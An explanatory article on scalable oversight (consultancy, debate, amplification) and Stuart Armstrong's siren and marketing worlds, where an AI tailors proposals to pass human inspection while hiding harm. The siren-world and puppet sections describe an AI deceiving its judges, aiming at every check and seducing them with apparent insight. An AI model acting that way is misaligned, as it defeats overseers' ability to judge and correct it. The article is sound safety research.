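# Siren worlds and other failures of oversight by explanation

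## Debate, amplification and the human judge

Oversight by explanation is a way of supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose work nobody can check directly. The system proposes an answer or a plan and gives reasons for it, and a judge accepts or rejects the proposal based on that presentation. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Debate and amplification, both published in 2018, are the best-known protocols of this kind. Critics have described several ways a judge could follow such a protocol faithfully and still approve something harmful. The extreme case is a siren world, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's term for an outcome designed to pass every check the judge makes while hiding something terrible.

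The wider research field is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, the usual strategy is to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably.

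### Why the judge needs an explanation

Training an AI system requires some way to tell good performance from bad. The rules of Go determine who won a game, and a person can check the label on a photograph by looking at the photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these tasks nor understand enough of the situation to grade someone else's attempt. Judging attempts by their outcomes works in principle, but a city comparing transit designs may wait ten years for each data point.

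Some questions or answers are too large for a human to judge easily. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the examples of asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, and of an answer that is a hundred-page report. Other questions require expertise the judge may lack. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which may depend on both medicine and law. It also lists ordinary cognitive bias among the reasons people's direct answers go wrong. Judges also have limited time, even when they know enough to answer.

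A judge in this position could reject everything she cannot verify, but she would lose most of what a very capable system can offer. She could also approve it unread, but that would not be supervision. The protocols below try a middle course in which the judge examines a small part of the problem, and the procedure is supposed to make that part informative about the rest.

### Consultancy

The simplest arrangement, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), has one expert and one judge. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The expert, called the consultant, defends an answer chosen at random, so he argues for the wrong one half the time. The two take turns, with the consultant arguing and the judge asking questions, until she decides to stop and states how probable she thinks each answer is. Each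 extra round lowers her score slightly, because with unlimited rounds she could extract everything the consultant knows.

The hope is only that a judge who asks good questions will notice when the expert's case is unsound. Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a baseline and a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not as a solution. In RLHF, a common method of training chatbots, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce whatever gets a high predicted rating. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the method trains models merely to sound truthful. Consultancy makes that danger explicit because the expert must mislead the judge in half the sessions, and nobody else present knows the subject.

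### Debate

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two equally capable AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

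*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska, until Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bali wins. She is not allowed to switch to Hawaii, because changing her answer concedes that Bali beat Alaska.

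The debaters never mention most of what could affect the choice, such as the beaches, jet lag, or what Alaska is like in summer. All the possible points, counterpoints and replies form a branching tree far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is still informative because the debaters chose it. If there had been a better objection to Bali than the passport, a strong debater in Alice's place would have used it. Similarly, a novice who cannot evaluate a single move in Go can learn something about which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play to the end and counting the score.

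The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies against a competent opponent will usually lose, and systems that practise against copies of themselves should move towards honest play. They present the claim as an empirical one, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their design does not require either system to lie, since both may give the same answer, but experimenters usually assign the sides so that one debater has to defend something false.

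### One path through an exponentially large argument

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the question. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and ask which questions each kind of supervision could settle.

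A judge working alone can settle the questions in P. One who checks the work of a single system can reach NP. With two debaters, the question q comes out in Alice's favour if she has an opening statement x that survives every reply y that Bob could make:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

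For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must now split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and because the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Suppose she claims four primes from 0 to 7, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. After two more rounds, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge, who has so far only checked four small sums, refutes this by dividing 15 by 3. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

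With only sixteen numbers, debate saves the judge little work. But each round halves the range, so a dispute about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits (about 10³⁰ of them) takes 100 rounds, after which the judge tests only one number.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. They also proved that for every problem efficient debate can solve, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

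These results show what is possible under optimal play. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the false half if there is one, and H makes no mistakes in its checks. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". A real Bob may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the error, and a real judge gets tired and favours some conclusions. The theorem still establishes that a judge's weakness does not by itself limit what debate can settle.

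### Amplification and HCH

Amplification starts from the same difficulty but has no opponent. A person, H, has to answer a question that is too hard for her. She breaks it into subquestions, gives these to several copies of an AI assistant, X, and assembles an answer from their replies. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the human and her assistants together. They then train X to predict the answers this combined system produces. The improved X assists her in the next round, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this basic form imitative amplification.

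At first X answers at random, so the human is effectively on her own. X learns to copy the simple answers she can give without help. She can then use X's simple answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X also learns, and the process repeats with harder questions. To compare two transit designs, for instance, she might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, and the question about cost splits into construction and maintenance. Weighing cheap construction against long delays takes a value judgment, and the hope is that X learns such judgments, as well as the skill of answering, from the way she combines the pieces.

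The idealised limit of the process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person who can question copies of herself, who can question further copies, with no limit on the number of levels. The consultation ends provided that each copy answers what she can and passes on only questions smaller than the one she received. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the appeal of HCH is the claim that its answers will be aligned with what people want, because it consists entirely of people trying to give a good answer.

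Whether its answers would also be good depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, that hard questions can be split into parts which a person can handle without seeing the whole. Ought, a research organisation that studied the idea, presents it as a thought experiment on its project page *Factored Cognition*. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy has 100 helpers of its own, about 2,500 hours of thinking go into your answer, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. It is unclear whether such a group could explain a field of physics that was new to all its members, and Ought left open which tasks would stay out of reach.

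Christiano and colleagues don't need the full hypothesis to hold at each step. If ten copies of X coordinated by a human do even 10 per cent better than one copy alone, X has something to learn from. They cite human organisations as evidence that coordination helps. This is fair but limited evidence, because organisations also employ people who spend years absorbing context that a 15-minute helper lacks. Their experiments used five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the human, and they say the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

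Debate and amplification are closely related. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens splitting a task into manageable pieces, as amplification does, to the way a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to verify. Both deal with a tree of questions and subquestions. Amplification computes an answer from all the branches, while in debate two systems that are supposed to know the tree argue over one path down it. The practical difference is that in basic amplification the human has to think of the important subquestion herself, such as the one about the passport, whereas in debate she can leave that to Alice.

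### Two jobs for the judge

The judge's verdict can be used in two quite different ways. One is to decide whether to approve a particular plan. In Barnes's example, a system recommends a plan and a second copy of the system objects that the plan would give the system a great deal of power. If the second copy can support this objection, the judge rejects the plan.

The judge may instead supply the reward signal for training, which is the main use Irving and colleagues had in mind. The system learns to win from her verdicts on many debates, and users can then take its opening answer without running a debate. Because human time is expensive, a second model would learn to predict her verdicts and judge most of the debates in her place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of the field that developers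 have begun to train models in this way. Approving an answer on the basis of a debate also depends on training. Barnes told Filan that one transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser was playing well, and it takes many rounds of training to give anyone a reason to think so.

In both jobs, the judge selects for whatever she accepts. When she approves plans, only the ones she accepts go ahead, and a system that can predict her reactions can choose what to show her accordingly. When she supplies the reward, each verdict makes the behaviour she favoured more likely. UK AISI observes that people judge experts partly by tone, confidence and crispness, and a judge who relies on those cues will reward them in false answers as well as true ones. The system need not intend any of this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility that it has no notion of truth apart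 from which answers people call best.

Amplification in its basic form puts less pressure on the human's judgement, because X copies the answers she gives with her assistants' help and does not search for whatever would please her most. X still learns to produce what she and her assistants would put forward as the answer. Christiano and colleagues also expect many important applications to train X to maximise a reward derived from the assisted human, which would bring back the search for her approval.

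Whether an option is good is therefore separate from whether it is judged good. UK AISI makes this distinction in its statement of the problem, where outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory even when the people rating them cannot see it. A transit design is good if it serves the city well over the decades it is in use, but it is judged good if the judge approves it after reading the case for it and asking questions. If she rejects a good design, she deprives the city of a better bus service, and if she accepts a bad one, she commits the city to the consequences. Debate and amplification are both meant to bring her verdict closer to the truth about the design. But the system is trained only on her verdict, not on how the buses are running ten years later.

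## Siren worlds: bad outcomes designed to pass inspection

The gap between being good and being judged good is most dangerous when someone deliberately exploits it. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) describes an extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI has harmful goals and can achieve them only by getting humans to approve its proposals.

### The thought experiment

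Suppose that an AI is malicious and has hidden this, but its makers have constrained it tightly. It can only design possible future worlds and present them to humans for inspection, each with a plan for bringing that world about. If the humans approve a world, its plan goes ahead. The constraints make the AI do this honestly, so it cannot show one world and build another. For simplicity, Armstrong also assumes that the plans work exactly as intended. The AI can choose only which worlds to show.

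Armstrong argues that this one choice is enough, because the AI can design a world that looks irresistibly attractive but conceals something hideous, and the humans will pick it themselves. The name "siren world" recalls the Sirens of Greek myth, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. In another discussion of the idea, one reader gave the example of a world where people constantly smile and sing about how happy they are, because anyone who stops will be shot. A judge who walked its streets and talked to its inhabitants would see and hear only happiness.

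The judge might do more than that. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything the humans bring to the decision, including their values and preferences, the ways they explore a world and follow up first impressions, the measures they use to summarise it, and any devious plans they make to find out what is really going on. A surprise test that the judge invents halfway through also counts as one of her inspection criteria.

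### Christiano's indirect normativity

Armstrong's inspiration was a proposal by Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the first papers on debate and amplification. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to specify a goal for a powerful AI without first working out what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for this strategy is indirect normativity. *Indirect decision theory* expresses it as a definition of the value U of a possible world w:

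U(w) = the verdict I would reach on w after idealised reflection

Christiano made the reflection concrete in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a short announcement from the same year. He describes placing a computer emulation of a person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, including unlimited computing power, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. The emulated person might begin by making herself a pleasant place to work and creating a community of colleagues, and she could simulate whole worlds before reaching a conclusion. The process outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI never has to run the computation, because it only has to reason about what the output would be.

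Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Armstrong took from the proposal its combination of a human verdict as the standard and a very powerful search for worlds that meet it. A world can do well on that standard by deserving the verdict or by corrupting the person who gives it. Readers of Christiano's announcement had already noticed a related danger, that the AI might influence the emulated person to settle on a goal that was easy to satisfy. One of them suggested that the emulated person should take no input from the AI. An inspector cannot use that defence, because she has to look at a world to judge it.

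### The argument and its premises

Armstrong states part of his argument outright and builds the rest into the story. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. A future world is far more complex than the criteria anyone could use to inspect it.
2. The builder knows those criteria well enough to predict what will pass.
3. Whatever passes becomes real.
4. The builder wants the result to be as bad as possible.

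Armstrong concludes that the builder can satisfy the criteria while placing great harm outside them, though he claims only that a superintelligent AI would "likely" succeed.

The claim about complexity is hard to deny, because nobody can inspect an entire civilisation, and many different worlds will therefore look the same to the judge. That doesn't mean any of those worlds is terrible, since a simple rule can sometimes exclude a whole class of harms. For example, a judge who could verify that a world contained no conscious beings would know that nobody in it was suffering, although requiring this would also exclude every future worth having. In the prime-counting debate, the judge had to test only one number to expose a false claim about the whole range.

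The argument therefore also assumes that some worlds that pass inspection contain severe harm. This is plausible when the judges are human, because they cannot fully state what they value and may be unable to tell from the outside whether a mind is suffering. A whole future is also so large that a small unexamined part could hold enormous misery. The assumption is less plausible for narrow proposals with a well-understood purpose, where the judge can list most of the ways things could go wrong.

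Christiano also questioned the complexity gap, commenting under Armstrong's post that he saw no clear reason for the search to be more powerful than the evaluation. His own proposal used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, never to look for good worlds. The judge in his proposal was an emulated person with unlimited computing power, who could examine every corner of a world. Armstrong wrote in a separate exchange that the more information an AI can pass to a human, the better its chance of seducing her. The two claims are compatible, because computing power would help the judge find a hidden prison camp but would not protect her from being changed by what she looks at.

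A judge could keep some of her criteria secret or inspect places at random, so that the builder doesn't know everything she will check. Suppose something terrible is happening in one per cent of places and she visits 500 at random. Her chance of missing it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one per cent. A builder who expects this will make the harm rarer, or hard to recognise on a visit. If it occurs in one place in a million, 500 visits will miss it 99.95 per cent of the time. In a future with a quadrillion inhabitants spread evenly, harm that rare would still have about a billion victims. Random inspection therefore limits how common the harm can be, but it restricts the builder less in larger worlds, where even a rare harm can have many victims.

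Approval is also rarely as final as it is in the story. A city that approves a transit design can stop building after the first line opens. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that judges should favour options that are reversible, have little impact, and leave the AI open to correction, though he wondered whether anyone could reliably check for these properties. If the judge can withdraw her approval later, the builder's task is harder, because he has to hide the harm for longer or make sure that nobody can stop the plan once the harm appears. The judge also has a reason to approve small steps instead of complete futures.

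### Seduction by apparent insight

Armstrong mentions that an AI might hack the human mind directly, perhaps with a series of coloured flashes, but he thinks he would fall for something much less exotic. The world he imagines looks complicated, wrong and frightening at first, with a hint of something more that makes him curious. As he looks deeper, he begins to see patterns and feels he is coming to understand both this world and the meaning of goodness. What he finds supports his ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, including some he had only half formed and others he did not know he had. He has new philosophical insights, and further exploration confirms them. He comes to see each doubt as another sign of how well the AI understands his values. Meanwhile, the suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach.

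None of this bypasses the judge's reasoning. She is curious and looks into what troubles her, and she changes her mind in response to what she finds. People would normally call that good judgement. The trouble is that resolving a doubt tells her something only if a bad world would have been less likely to resolve it. In terms of Bayes' rule, each resolved doubt multiplies the odds that the world is good by

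P(doubt resolved | good world) / P(doubt resolved | siren world)

If the builder has prepared an answer to everything she might ask, the lower probability is close to 1. The ratio can then hardly be greater than 1, so her investigation gives her almost no reason to become more confident, and may even give her a reason to become less confident. Suppose she would resolve each doubt 90 per cent of the time in a good world that nobody designed for her inspection, and every time in a siren world. If the doubts are independent, resolving twenty out of twenty multiplies the odds that she is looking at a siren world by about eight. A careful builder would therefore leave a few questions open, as they would be in a good world.

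The judge's values may also shift while she inspects a world, and she may end up judging it by criteria she acquired from it. Armstrong says elsewhere that human beliefs and preferences are not clearly distinct, so an AI's influence can range from leaving someone with false beliefs to changing what she wants. The judge could refuse to let the inspection alter her values, but then she would also reject real moral learning. Armstrong regards defining which changes are legitimate as the main challenge here, and he does not claim to have solved it.

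People tend to believe they would see through such a scheme. Armstrong asks anyone who thinks so to imagine the AI fooling someone else.

### Adding more checks

Armstrong argues that the AI can also design a world to pass more thorough inspection. If the judge asks for summary statistics, runs automated tests, and only then looks at the world herself, the AI will design a world that passes the statistics and the tests and also appeals to her. The inspection criteria include every method the judge uses, so any check she adds becomes another one the world is designed to pass.

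One reader proposed that the AI should submit its design in an open format, so that people and other AIs could examine how the inhabitants work and whether they are really free. This would expose some deceptions, but a complete design for a civilisation is as complicated as the civilisation itself. The examiners would also need to know which arrangements of a mind amount to freedom, and their answer would become another criterion the design has to meet.

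Armstrong concludes that there is no way around the problem, but his argument supports only the slightly weaker claim that a builder can aim at any check. The builder may not be able to beat every check, because some can be passed only by having the property being tested. For example, dividing a number by 3 settles whether 3 is one of its factors, however the number is presented. If the judge had a test like that for torture, the builder would have to leave torture out. More checks can therefore make the worst passing world less bad, but they give no guarantee as long as they miss something the judge cares about.

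Armstrong allows one exception. Inspection would be safe if the criteria were perfect and already included a correct account of what is good, because they would then catch any harm the AI designed in. But anyone who had such criteria would already have solved the problem of making AI friendly and could give the solution to the AI as its goal, so there would be little need for inspection. A judge who only wants to avoid catastrophe might not need a full account of what is good, since she has to recognise terrible worlds but not rank good ones. Her test would still have to hold up against a designer more intelligent than she is.

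### Siren worlds without a builder

In the second step of his argument, Armstrong removes the malicious AI. If an AI could design a siren world, that world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it. An unrestricted search through all possible futures would eventually find one, and the judge would inspect and approve it, although nobody had meant to deceive her. Armstrong calls the evil AI an "intuition pump", a device for making it easy to see that such worlds are possible.

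If a malicious AI could build a siren world, then siren worlds exist, but how likely a search is to find one is a separate question. The malicious AI aims directly for a siren world, so their rarity doesn't matter. Without a builder, the danger depends on how broad the search is and how it chooses among the worlds that pass inspection.

Armstrong raises the objection that it seems easier to be happy than to pretend to be happy while suffering. A siren world has to contain both the bad things and a vast apparatus for concealing them, which should make it more complex than a world that is simply good. Good worlds should therefore far outnumber siren worlds among those that do best on inspection. Suppose a search halves a world's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. If the concealment takes 20 bits to describe, a siren world gets about a millionth of the weight of a good world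 that is otherwise equally complex.

The argument depends heavily on the two worlds being otherwise equally complex. A good world also has to meet many demands, including all the ones the judge forgot to check, while a siren world has to meet only those she does check, and its hidden part can be terrible in any number of ways. Concealment may not need a separate mechanism either. In the world of people who sing because they are afraid, the threat that causes the suffering also hides it. Another reader pointed out that a future run by an almost friendly AI, botched in some respect, might look much like a siren world. He expected botched attempts to be more common than successful ones.

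Nobody has done the count that would settle this, and it is unclear what to count. Armstrong does not try to refute the complexity objection but turns to marketing worlds, which need no hidden evil and rank highest because they are optimised to seem good. The objection makes it reasonable to think that an undirected search would seldom find a true siren world, but it does not apply to a builder who is looking for one.

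### Replies to Armstrong's post

A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* objected that nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes, so a siren world could not be shown to him and could not mislead him. Armstrong replied that the problem still matters because Christiano's proposal faces it, and because people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and approve or reject it. In another exchange, he added that the AI does not need a full simulation. It can choose which features to show in detail, or describe the world in text in answer to the judge's questions.

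This reply makes the idea more relevant to oversight by explanation, where a judge reads an account of a plan but never sees the future it would create. It also stretches the original concept. A reader in that exchange pointed out that totalitarian movements had already won people over with visions of an ideal society, without simulating anything. The critic answered that this was an ordinary human failure to think things through, and that calling it a siren world changed the term's meaning. He had a point, because the original siren world survives close inspection, whereas many political visions succeed because nobody inspects them closely.

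The same critic asked why anyone would consult an AI they could not trust. The critic argued that people who trusted their AI could ask it to learn what is good from a large collection of human culture and explain what it had found, and that nobody should let an untrusted AI explore possible futures for them. Armstrong agreed about the untrusted AI, and called this another argument against using an AI that is constrained but not friendly. He explained elsewhere that he assumes the constraints can be imposed in order to see whether they would make the arrangement safe. Since they would not, nobody needs to work out how to impose them. In practice, a developer may not know whether its system is trustworthy, and might hope to find out partly by inspecting what the system proposes.

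Another objection was that the problem is just overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its training data too closely and does badly on new cases. Armstrong agreed that the two are close in everyday terms. Strictly speaking, though, an overfitted model has learned random noise, while the AI in his story aims at human approval instead of a good outcome. He added that the AI might need less data to seduce people than to produce a truly good world. The distinction affects the remedy. More data usually reduces overfitting, but here more examples of what the judge approves would teach the AI to predict her approval more accurately.

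### A test for a synthesised utility function

Armstrong returned to siren worlds in a 2019 research agenda, which proposes a way to construct a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every possible world) from one person's preferences. The method starts from small comparisons in that person's mind, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. Some preferences are about other preferences, like the wish to be more generous, and these adjust the weights of the rest.

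Part of the design addresses the kind of seduction Armstrong imagined in 2014. The process gathers preferences with short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. It can include a preference that depends on hearing a good argument, but only if the argument is short enough to be unlikely to manipulate her. Armstrong notes that a general wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would undo this protection.

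Siren worlds come up at a later stage, when the designers ask whether the finished function could be a disaster. Armstrong answers that the function can be judged by an outside standard, even though it is supposed to contain everything the person wants, because some concerns do not fit its format. Someone who fears a siren world worries that her own approval might mislead her, and treating this worry as one more preference to weigh against the others could miss its point. He therefore suggests checking the finished function against a few higher-level criteria. He also calls a "Last Judge", a final reviewer who can reject the result, a sensible precaution, especially where an error would do more harm than perfection would do good.

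The Last Judge is again a person inspecting something too complicated for her to understand fully. Whether the siren argument applies to her depends on how the designers use her verdict. If the synthesis ignores her reactions, it has no tendency to produce a function that would fool her, and a single veto does little to change that. But the designers might keep revising the process until she accepts the result, or, as Armstrong mentions, have an AI apply the higher-level criteria during the synthesis. In either case, the process would select for a function that passes the final check.

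## Marketing worlds: selecting for approval without a deceiver

Even if a search through possible futures seldom finds a true siren world, Armstrong argues that it can go wrong in a more ordinary way, by selecting what he calls a "marketing world". This is a world that ranks highest on the inspection criteria because it is the best at seeming good. Unlike a siren world, it need not hide any evil, and nobody has to want to deceive the judge. The search keeps whatever impresses the judge most, and such a world may be terrible in every respect that doesn't affect that impression.

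### The puppets

Armstrong points out that people in a truly good world would not keep announcing their happiness for the benefit of a possible observer. If they did, the observer would have reason to doubt them. But a search that ranks worlds by how happy their inhabitants appear will still tend to favour worlds where people constantly say they are happy.

In a comment under his post, he asks readers to imagine two superintelligences. One has a group of happy, independent people whom it does not aggressively compel. The other has human-looking puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and an outside observer cannot detect the control. The observer scores both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know about. Which superintelligence will get the higher score?

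The puppeteer can make its puppets copy whatever the free people would do, so it can at least match their score. It can also stage behavior that free people would never keep up. Real people quarrel, get bored and have bad mornings, which lowers their score on most scales of apparent happiness. The observer could reverse the result with a test that only free people can pass, but the example assumes that no such test is available. The puppeteer conceals its control, but it only has to want a high score and doesn't have to wish anyone harm.

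### Approval as value plus error

A simple model shows how selection alone produces a gap between approval and value. Let the judge's approval A of a candidate be its true value V plus an error E, which covers everything that makes the candidate look better or worse than it is:

A = V + E

Suppose value V and error E are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Approval then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution is about 4.86 on average, so the candidate with the highest approval out of a million has an expected approval of 4.86 × √2, or about 6.9. Because V and E have the same variance, each accounts for half of this on average, which makes the winner's expected value about 3.4. A judge who treats approval as a measure of value will therefore expect the winner to be about twice as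 valuable as it is on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both means are zero, it reduces to

E[V | A = a] = a × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where E[V | A = a] is the expected value of a candidate with approval a. If the judge is less reliable and her errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the winner's score is value. The best of a million candidates then has an expected approval of 15.4 and is worth about 1.5.

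More search still helps in this model. With the original, smaller errors, the top-rated of a billion candidates has an expected approval of about 8.6 and an expected value of about 4.3. The judge is more disappointed than with fewer candidates, but she gets a better one.

Decision theorists call this predictable disappointment the optimiser's curse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidates will not be as good as the general trend suggests. Shrinking each estimate towards the average, which in the model above means halving every score, removes the disappointment but does not change which candidate ranks first.

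Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. In another of their examples, values have a standard deviation of 1 and every measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A candidate that measures 11 is then almost certainly worth 1, while one that measures −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so a judge who knows how the errors work will choose the second. But if she is wrong about the pattern of her errors, her corrected estimates will be wrong too.

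### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal distributions make extreme errors very rare. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, which means that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens when a judge selects on approval and her errors are of this kind. If value and error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, then

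E[V | A ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Even if the judge sets the bar t very high, the candidates that clear it will be no better on average than candidates picked at random. A very high score could come from a fairly large value plus a fairly large error, or from an enormous error alone. With heavy-tailed errors, the second is much more likely, so a very high score is almost no evidence of high value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

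For example, suppose that value is still normally distributed, but the error exceeds 10 in one candidate out of a thousand and 100 in one out of a million, so that its probability falls with the cube of its size. The best of a million candidates will typically score around 100. Hardly any candidate is worth more than 5, so the error determines which candidate ranks first. A candidate that scores 100 has an expected value of only about 0.04, compared with about 0.4 for one that scores 10. Among the top candidates, a higher score therefore indicates lower value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect with normal errors, but the same reversal when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

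How bad this is depends on the average candidate. If the candidates are transit designs by competent planners, the judge has wasted her time searching but still gets an ordinary design. If they are all the futures that physics allows, the average candidate probably contains no living people.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent of value and has a light enough tail, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected candidates grows without limit as the approval threshold rises. The result can fail without independence, as in their example of a judge who assesses very good and very bad candidates perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, about candidates worth between −1 and 1. An approval of 6 or more then comes from an overrated mediocre candidate roughly a million times as often as from an excellent one. However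 long the search continues, it will end with a candidate worth no more than 1, although none of the errors has a heavy tail.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Armstrong calls the problem of marketing worlds an epistemic version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

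Regressional Goodhart is the optimiser's curse. The judge selects on value plus noise, so the winner tends to have favourable noise.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but Demski and Garrabrant note that carrying one will not make it rain. If careful planners of bus routes write long reports, a judge who rewards length will get longer reports but the same routes.

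In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, ordinary people who smile more are probably happier, but the world with the most smiling that a superintelligence could build may be full of puppets rather than happy people.

Adversarial Goodhart needs an intelligent agent that manipulates the measure, as the builder of a siren world does. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large and rich enough search space is bound to include some candidates that carry out adversarial strategies, even if the person running the search has no hostile intent.

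Marketing worlds are mainly a case of extremal Goodhart. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post explained why the correlation between seeming good and being good, which holds across all worlds, might break down among worlds that already seem excellent. Further real improvements are hard to find among these worlds, but exploiting a human bias is about as easy as before. A search for worlds that seem even better will therefore increasingly select ones that exploit the judge's mistakes. He added that the selected world might still be very good, though not as good as the best one available.

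According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four mechanisms tend to appear in sequence as optimisation increases, from regressional to adversarial. This makes small trials less informative than they seem. If a judge compares ten transit designs and her favourites turn out well, she learns how reliable her approval is among ten designs, but much less about the winner of a search through ten billion. Shrinking her estimates does not solve this, because a wide enough search will also find proposals that look good by the corrected estimates.

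### When sirens are rare

How much damage a rare siren world does depends on how the judge chooses. Suppose that one candidate in ten thousand is acceptable to her and one in a billion is a siren world that outranks everything else. If she picks at random among the candidates she finds acceptable, her chance of picking a siren is

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. If she ranks ten billion candidates and takes the best, she should expect about ten sirens among them, and the chance that there are none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Any siren in the pool wins, so she almost certainly ends up with one.

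| How the judge chooses | Chance of ending up with a siren world |
|---|---|
| First acceptable candidate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best of 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 33.5 million | 1 in 30 |
| Best of a billion | 63 per cent |
| Best of ten billion | 99.995 per cent |

The candidates and the judge's criteria are the same in every row. Only the amount of selection changes.

One commenter objected that a smaller search cannot improve the odds, because it contains sirens and acceptable worlds in the same proportions as a larger one. That is correct if the judge picks a world at random. Armstrong replied that the judge picks the top-ranked world, so the result depends on whether the pool contains any sirens. The judge should choose a pool large enough to contain an acceptable world but too small to be likely to contain a siren. With the figures above, a pool of 100,000 has about ten acceptable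 worlds and a one in 10,000 chance of containing a siren.

### Taking less than the best

Armstrong's main remedy is to satisfice, or accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The judge would define an acceptable world as one she thinks is pretty good, or even really great, and choose at random among those that qualify. He expects the result to have positive value because acceptable worlds far outnumber siren and marketing worlds, which have to meet very specific criteria.

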